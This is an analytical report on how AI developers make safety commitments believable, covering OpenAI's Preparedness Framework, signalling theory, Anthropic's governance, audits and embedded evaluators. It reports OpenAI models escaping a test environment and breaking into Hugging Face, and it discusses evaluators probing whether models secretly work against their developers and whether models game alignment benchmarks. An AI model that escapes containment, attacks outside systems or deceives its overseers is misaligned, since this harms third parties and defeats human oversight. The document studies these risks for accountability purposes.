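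Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter version of the clause, in which OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". That line comes from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the policy. The next sentence of the post gives the conditions, so quoting the line alone makes the clause seem to commit OpenAI to less than it does.

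The clause has a trigger, limits on the adjustment and a duty to publish. It has no dates, so OpenAI could announce an adjustment after making it and need not restore the safeguards if the rival improves. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision, so the judges are all insiders. Staying "more protective" than a rival also demands little if the rival has no safeguards. Two companies that both kept to such a clause could not take turns undercutting each other's safeguards, because whichever relaxed its own would have to remain more protective than the other, but both could still relax theirs in response to the least careful developer in the world.

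### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Much of the argument over whether OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards is about the wording of two neighbouring columns in a table, one for the risk that a capability creates and one for the safeguards. For High capability in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, appear only in the risk column. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant the condition to apply to the safeguards too.

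This reading has some support. OpenAI calls the last column's contents "risk-specific" guidelines, and under the framework staff are to choose safeguards by working out how a risk could arise in a particular deployment. OpenAI even accepts a model's inability to act autonomously as one possible argument that a misaligned model could not do severe harm.

But a company that relies on this argument needs evidence for it. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had used substitutes. US government testers had found the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That falls well short of running an attack unsupervised, but it should have led OpenAI to require stronger evidence. OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that capability out,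 but took the lack of good evidence for autonomy as a reason to go ahead.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The criticism is fair even if OpenAI was honest about what it had meant, and it is more serious now that a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A few words in the safeguards column, such as "if the model has long-range autonomy or we cannot rule it out", would have made the rule clear.

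In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because they had reportedly worked on their own for days, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The break-in also started an argument about the framework's top level, Critical. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had done so on a plain reading, but he conceded that "of all severity levels" might require more severe flaws than the ones they used (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). A model can also reach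 Critical by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, and the phrase about severity doesn't apply there. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical.

A few weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI then paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. If the threshold had been vaguer, OpenAI could have continued training without breaking its commitment.

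OpenAI then described its new monitoring in terms that an auditor could check. The system samples every token (a word or fragment of a word) that a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. It adds about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. The weakness of this rule is that OpenAI decides which models are that capable. It had underestimated the model that escaped, and so had not been monitoring it.

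### Statements of belief

A company can also state a belief clearly enough for others to check whether it was right. That means saying what it expects to happen and by when, how confident it is, and what evidence would change its mind.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives its author's views and not the whole institute's, criticises OpenAI for not wording its expectations so that they can be tested. On a web page about safety, OpenAI said it now expected AGI to come through a "continuous" process instead of at a single moment. Forecasters usually call progress continuous if it follows the trend in past data. But OpenAI also expected that, within a few years, AI would begin to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. The essay suggests that OpenAI probably meant something like "slow and gradual", which doesn't fit with centuries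 of change in a few years. If OpenAI meant "predictable", that is little reassurance, because it is predicting upheaval.

OpenAI could answer that progress may be both continuous and fast, and that small steps between models would still let it apply lessons from one model to the next. That view is coherent, and it would be testable if OpenAI said how large a jump between two models would refute it.

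The essay also objects that OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to build AI and learn along the way, when a decent chance of human extinction is a reason to wait. It compares this to old tobacco and oil company advertisements that stressed what science did not yet know. The comparison is harsh on a company that had asked its critics for feedback, and the disagreement is mostly about strategy. A complaint about an omission is easier to check. OpenAI cited its 2022 research on AI-written critiques as a safety method that scales with more capable models, but left out its own 2023 statement that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". Readers could not tell whether it had changed its mind. OpenAI conceded that its central hope, using more capable AI to align superintelligence, was "not yet proven" and that evidence might change its approach, but it did not say in that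 passage what result would change it.

Others accuse OpenAI's leaders of contradicting themselves. *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?*, an opinion piece, lists about a dozen claims and the audience each one suits. Recruits hear that OpenAI will probably build and own world-changing AI, the public hears that the company isn't making anything dangerous, and investors hear that safety will cost little. The piece advises readers to ignore the messages and watch what the company does, which looks like the behaviour of any fast-growing startup.

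One reader replied that OpenAI was not making all of these claims at once. They had never seen it make two of them, including the one about danger, and said it had dropped others. Another doubted that Altman privately thinks AI is safe, since in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A third agreed with the piece and thought that Altman says whatever is useful at the time. The list is mostly undated paraphrases, so it can't establish that anyone contradicted themselves. The piece's questions for Altman are more useful, such as what percentage of the staff works only on long-term safety and whether OpenAI's plans would still work if international coordination failed.

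### What precision costs

A company can meet an exact target and miss its purpose. Gallagher reports that after xAI released the coding model that exceeded the company's limit on lying, it released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% against a limit of 50%. A model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time. OpenAI could likewise have met its 20% pledge with experiments that used a lot of computing power but taught it little.

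Exact thresholds also put pressure on the people who measure against them. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls as a result. A vague policy creates less of this pressure because no test result would have serious consequences for the company.

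Some dangers are hard to define a threshold for. OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that the company can measure it. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, mainly because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and called for solutions across society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, since OpenAI would still have to do its own part even if society helped.

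The best argument for flexibility is that a precise promise may require the wrong action. OpenAI has written that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, so a strict halt could stop the research needed to end it. Rules also go out of date quickly. Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards in legislation, and companies have the same problem when they write their own. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update was finished, and OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026.

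These are good reasons to leave the choice of safeguards open, but they don't apply to the rest of a commitment. A company that can't yet say which safeguard will work can still say who will choose it, by what date, and what the public will be told about the choice. It can also write the purpose next to the number and ask the judge to report any case where the company met the number but defeated the purpose. This gives the judge more discretion, so it helps only if the judge is someone other than the company.

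## Giving outsiders reason to believe a promise

A company can make a precise promise that it doesn't mean, or one that it means today but finds too burdensome to keep next year. Economists and political scientists have studied both problems for half a century, mostly in job applicants and governments, and much of their work applies to AI companies.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something that a listener doesn't, and a listener whose decision affects them both. A speaker with a reason to exaggerate can't make precise claims believable, but can sometimes still give the listener a rough idea of the truth. Under some further assumptions, the listener learns more when the two sides want similar things.

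Suppose a company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and regulators think every score is equally likely. The company wants them to believe the score is 10 points higher than it is. If it announced exact scores, it would inflate them, and regulators would stop taking them at face value. It can credibly tell them only whether the score is above or below 30. Regulators who hear "below 30" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above 30" will guess 65. A company with a true score of 30 wants them to guess 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A company with any other score does best by sending the true message. If the company wanted to add 25 points or more, regulators would learn nothing from its messages.

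According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything if speaker and listener want the same outcome, and it reveals nothing if one side's gain is always the other's loss. A company can therefore expect a rival to believe its warning about a flaw in software they both use. It can't expect as much when it says "we will slow down if you do", because each would profit if only the other slowed down.

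A company that breaks a promise loses some goodwill, so most corporate promises are not quite cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, listeners can verify whatever the speaker tells them, so the speaker can keep quiet but can't lie.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act or statement from which an insincere speaker would lose more than they gain. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973 with the example of education. If studying is easier for able people, employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal works because it is harder to send for people who lack the quality in question. A large donation to safety research is therefore weak evidence of a company's sincerity if an insincere rival could get the same good publicity for the same money.

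In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) adapted the idea to governments in a crisis and distinguished two kinds of signal. A government sinks costs when it pays in advance, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a threat in public, so that its voters will punish it for backing down. An AI company sinks costs when it builds a testing facility, and it ties its hands when it tells staff and customers that it will pause.

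In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although this makes war more likely, since a leader who can't back down may have to fight. A company that ties its hands similarly risks having to keep a promise that turns out to be a mistake. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon admitted was a puzzle. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* offers a possible explanation with a model in which leaders can bluff when a single act, such as a military build-up, both sinks costs and ties hands. Such an act also makes the government stronger. Safety research can be an ambiguous signal in the same way, because a company that learns to control its models better also has a better product to sell.

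### How large the penalty has to be

Imagine a project that would never pause voluntarily. It gains 8 by carrying on when its safety measures fall behind. It gains another 5 if outsiders believe that it would pause, perhaps because good researchers join and regulators leave it alone. If it promises to pause and breaks the promise, it incurs a penalty of B.

| What the project does | What it gets |
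|---|---|
| Promises nothing and carries on | 8 |
| Promises to pause, then carries on | 8 + 5 − B = 13 − B |
| Promises to pause, then pauses | 5 |

A project gains from a false promise if 13 − B is more than 8, so a penalty B above 5 deters it. But once a project has promised, it gets 5 by pausing and 13 − B by carrying on, so it does better to pause only if B is above 8. A penalty of 6 would deter projects from making promises they don't intend to keep, but it would not stop a project that promised in good faith from carrying on if it was later tempted to.

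The temptation can also grow, and in AI it can grow quickly. If carrying on is later worth 20, breaking the promise brings 25 − B, and even a sincere promise needs a penalty above 20. A penalty of 10, which was ample at the start, would then be far too small. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which he considered disappointing. If the gain from carrying on grew at that rate, it would rise from 8 to more than 20 within three quarters. A company could allow for this by setting the penalty as a share of its revenue instead of a fixed sum.

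These figures are correct only if outsiders always notice a broken promise. If they notice only half the time, each penalty has to be twice as large, which is one reason to let evaluators work inside the company.

Small penalties may also fail to make a promise more credible. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) ran experiments on how people judge signals in international politics. For most kinds of cost, a signal gained credibility only when the cost was high. The exception was a cost that the sender could later recover by keeping its word, which helped even when it was small. Investors and AI researchers may not react exactly as Quek's subjects did, but a company that stakes a token sum on its promise may be wasting the money.

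A listener can also work out how far a promise should change their mind. Suppose 50 of 100 projects are sincere, and all 50 promise to pause, as do 40% of the insincere ones (20 projects). Of the 70 projects that promised, 50 are sincere, so hearing the promise should raise a listener's confidence that a project is sincere from 50% to about 71%. If every insincere project promised too, the listener would learn nothing, and if only 10% of them did, confidence would rise to about 91%.

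A sincere project may still break its promise. If a third of sincere projects would give way when the temptation grew, the chance that a given promise would be kept is only about 48%. Silence is also weaker evidence of bad faith than the example implies, because a sincere project may refuse to promise something it fears it will later have good reason not to do.

### Decoding Intentions and the row it caused

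In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They used four mechanisms, which Quek derives from two questions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example from CSET |
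|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | None, the money is gone | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investments in models that people can interpret more easily |
| Instalment costs | Later | None, the payments continue | Sustained accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |

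CSET counts any statement as a costly signal if backing down would do the sender some political, reputational or financial harm. Almost every public promise meets that definition, so calling one a costly signal doesn't show that it should be believed. That depends on how much the sender would lose by breaking the promise compared with what it would gain.

The study compared two companies that had tried to show they were responsible. OpenAI had published a system card, a report on a model's risks and tests, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. According to a passage from the study quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, this showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT had seemed to spur. The study classed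 the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost.

On a podcast in 2026, Amodei recalled that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race, NDTV reported. He also said that the company had lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That loss was real, but it had two weaknesses as a signal. Nobody knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic can't have known how much it was giving up. By Amodei's account, only a couple of other companies could see how powerful such models were, so the wider public didn't know until later that Anthropic was giving anything up.

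Toner was on OpenAI's board when the study came out. Altman reprimanded her for it, writing that it put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, according to an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism described. The Decoder, citing the New Yorker, reports that he then spoke to directors one at a time about replacing her. The directors compared accounts and concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach ham-fisted but denied being manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023. Toner later said that after years of innocuous-sounding excuses, the four directors who voted to dismiss him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", Fortune (2024) reported.

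Even directors with a legal right to oversee the company felt they could not rely on what its chief executive told them. Outsiders know far less than directors do, so they have more reason to want something beyond his word.

### Devices that companies use to bind themselves

OpenAI relied mainly on control by a nonprofit to make its promises believable. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. It dismissed Altman, but he was back after four and a half days, under pressure from Microsoft and the staff, and Toner lost her board seat. The company depended on Microsoft and the staff for money and labour, so they could undo the board's decision. Toner still counted the episode as a success because Altman was now "on notice that people are watching". The episode is a poor test of whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model, because a review by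 the law firm WilmerHale found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that Altman tended to set up structures that constrained him "on paper" and later get around them. That is one person's judgement, but the events of 2023 show that formal control can be much weaker than it looks.

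OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance their shareholders' interests against the public good. This status protects directors who turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's very high offer because they distrusted him. A benefit corporation's directors could have weighed other considerations. But ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The status therefore allows restraint but requires little of it. Under Delaware law a board and a majority of the voting shares can normally remove it, and there is no well-known case in which it stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from doing something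 profitable.

Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds special shares that let it elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). According to Anthropic, it can also remove directors. This gives the trust more power than an advisory board, but the directors it elects still owe duties to the stockholders, and the trustees have to be willing to use their power. For a time, they had chosen only one director when they were entitled to three.

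Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing of October 2026 as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The company has five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amodei and six other founders will together have 50.1% of the votes through a single share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). That majority applies to general shareholder matters, while the trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

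Founder control does protect Anthropic from impatient investors, and the company may need that protection. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. In the worked example, the founders' votes reduce the pressure to carry on, but they also leave few people able to penalise the founders for carrying on. The best-known test of the trust came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, although its original policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have objected and lost. Either way, the trust did not preserve the promise, and a published statement of the trustees' view would have shown outsiders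 how effective the trust's oversight is.

A windfall clause commits a company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, for instance more than 1% of the world's economic output. Signing one costs nothing while such profits are remote, and the company will be most tempted to escape it once it applies. The company can usually undo the clause unless somebody else has a contractual right to the money. OpenAI once had a related commitment, a cap on investors' returns (100 times their stake for the earliest investors), but dropped it in the 2025 restructuring. Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its shares to a charitable fund, and its founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth, ABC News reports. A gift of shares is firmer than a promised percentage of future profits, because the company can't take the shares back once it has handed them over.

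The founders' pledge might also affect their decisions. If they cared only about the money they kept, giving away 80% would reduce a personal gain of 8 to 1.6. But they may care just as much about having more to give, and the pledge doesn't reduce what other shareholders would gain. No known decision about building or releasing a model has depended on either pledge.

Revenue that a company has already forgone is better evidence, because nobody can undo the loss. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI stepped in within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). An insincere company would probably not have accepted those losses. Yet at about the same time Anthropic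 narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models so that it would apply only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A refusal that loses a company money is therefore evidence about how it makes that kind of decision, and doesn't bind it next time. A company that gives up revenue over weapons may still be unwilling to lose its place at the frontier.

Some restraint also benefits the company that shows it. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because of its hacking abilities, and gave access to selected partners. The company gave up sales, but it also let everyone know how powerful its model was. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) cites TIME's finding that leading companies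 increasingly restrict their most capable models, so withholding one no longer sets a company apart. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai reports that some observers link Anthropic's call for an industry-wide slowdown to its stock-market listing. The timing makes the call weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be from a company with nothing to sell, though it doesn't prove a commercial motive.

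Anthropic could have sent a more expensive signal in the filing by telling investors plainly how much profit it would sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz thinks it instead played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will let in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. This is less inspiring than a promise to stop alone, but it is easier to believe because Anthropic would lose less by keeping it.

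### When the listener is an AI system

Companies may also want AI systems to believe their promises. A company might offer a model a reward for revealing that its goals differ from those its makers intended. Lukas Finnveden, who proposed a policy for such cases in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, points out that a model has good reason to doubt the offer, because developers habitually test models with invented scenarios and control most of what a model sees. If a model met 99 staged offers for every real one and could not tell them apart, it should put the chance that an offer was real at 1%, so even a sincere company could get no useful answer.

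Developers need invented scenarios to find out whether a model would do something dangerous, so Finnveden suggests keeping only certain situations free of deception. Companies would not stage false deals, and they would choose a string of text that they never use alongside a lie. They would also compensate a model for any harm it suffered by helping them, especially if they had deceived it. They would save the model and the relevant records so that they could do this.

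Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. Only designated administrators could mark a statement as honest, and the company would filter the markers out of everything users type. It would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The policy allows marked statements to be false in two cases. They may appear in the text a model first learns from, so that the model can read realistic discussions of the policy, and the company may test some models on marked lies if it has trained those models not to trust the markers.

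The draft leaves important parts unfinished, including how firmly the company is committed to each rule and how it could change them. The intention to compensate models is explicitly not yet a firm commitment. No law stops a company from defrauding an AI system, so a company that lied would mostly face whatever penalties staff and the public imposed, and would lose a channel of communication it may badly need later. Forethought also wants models to learn from the company's real records, including any violations of the policy, and hopes that advanced models could tell genuine public discussion from forgeries. If they can't, the honesty policy will look to them like another invented scenario.

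## Letting outsiders see whether the plan is followed

An AI system that doubts its developer's offer sees only what the developer shows it, but people outside the company can read its reports, ask for the records behind them, send someone to work inside the company, or listen to its staff. The table orders these checks by how much they rely on the company's word, from most to least. The examples use the imaginary company that pledged at least 15% of its chip-hours to safety research.

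| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own report | The share the company says it spent | Whatever the company omits or gets wrong | The company |
| A report that outsiders review | Loose definitions, or conclusions that the figures don't support | Records the reviewers don't know about | The company |
| An audit with access to records | Product testing logged as safety research | Chips missing from the logs, and anything that happens after the auditors leave | The company, unless a law or contract requires the audit |
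| An embedded evaluator | A plan, still under discussion, to move chips to a product launch | Meetings and systems outside the agreed access | The company, with the same exception |
| Disclosure by staff | An order to keep some chips off the logs | Anything that nobody who knows of it will report | Nobody entirely, but the company can punish it |

### Reports, reviews and audits

A company's own report at least gives outsiders a statement to check. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR had read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated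 that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been true, but people who read only that statement could not tell how close to two Anthropic's estimate was.

Reviewers depend on what the company gives them. For a review in October 2025, METR saw an unredacted internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions on which its assessment rested, but could not publish the answers. An arrangement like this can catch weak reasoning by an honest company, but it might well miss a lie on the checklist.

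Auditors examine the records for themselves. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explains why its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be called an audit. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

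Proposals for third-party audits are older than companies' safety frameworks. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors argued that published principles were not enough and that developers should make claims outsiders can verify. They recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund these audits. Brundage later left OpenAI and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

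*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. It describes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

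In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to test it. Cotra points out that companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine its developers. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra would therefore rather make the evidence itself public, so that researchers can develop standards by arguing over it.

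This objection is stronger against audits of safety than against audits of promises. No auditor can yet certify that a frontier model is safe, but an auditor can find out whether the company ran a promised test before a release, or whether it used 15% of its chip-hours as it said it would.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so even if other companies did not (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

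The advantage of embedded evaluation over an ordinary audit is mostly timing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees. They could therefore learn that a company was about to break a commitment while there was still time to object. They could also learn about the company's operating strategy, which outsiders cannot learn from published documents.

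The consulting firm Accenture was the first partner, announced on 18 September. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. It was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

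METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November. The work had begun on 12 August, before Amodei's commitment, and lasted eleven weeks. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

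Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The evaluators say they could share their highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said this material was confidential and might help rival developers move faster.

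Anthropic's reason is plausible, because evidence of how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could reasonably be interpreted in several ways, so another expert might have read it differently. For now, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement because METR sells no models, and adding a second evaluator with the same access would be better still.

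Gyges doesn't think METR can be a meaningful check, because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. But METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of their computing for free, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. It has also disagreed with a company it was reviewing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

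Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Revoking access would embarrass Anthropic if METR were free to announce it. A contract could partly fix this by setting a minimum term and requiring both sides to announce an early end. A law would fix more, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would require embedded evaluators, among other things.

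### What other companies have done

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House commitment it had signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

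OpenAI bases each group's access on what its evaluation needs. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Narrow access is easier to secure and may be enough to answer a well-chosen question, but an evaluator who can see only one training run won't find out if something worse happened in another.

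Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. If an employee contradicts the official account, Apollo therefore can't publish the contradiction without supporting evidence.

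Google and Meta appear from public evidence to have opened up less to outsiders. In early 2026, both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except what the report notes. Google and Meta also signed the White House commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which a company could keep without having any of them work in its offices.

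### Staff as a channel to the outside

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company wrote that an internal investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no details.

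The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made people inside the company less willing to disagree openly.

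These accounts are partly compatible, because a researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send something the rules forbid. To decide between them, an outsider would need the messages, the policy as it stood at the time, and examples of how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar material. If the policy did not say clearly what staff could tell an evaluator the company had invited, OpenAI would bear much of the blame even if the researchers had technically broken it. If the researchers had passed on secrets unrelated to METR's investigation, the company would have a much better case.

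Whoever is right, the dispute makes embedded evaluation harder. An evaluator relies on employees to explain what the records mean and to mention records it didn't know to request. Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR will probably clear every message with a lawyer or not write at all. A company that wants candid interviews could publish a list of what staff may tell evaluators, promise not to discipline anyone who shares those things in good faith, and let the evaluator report publicly if it believes the company has broken that promise.

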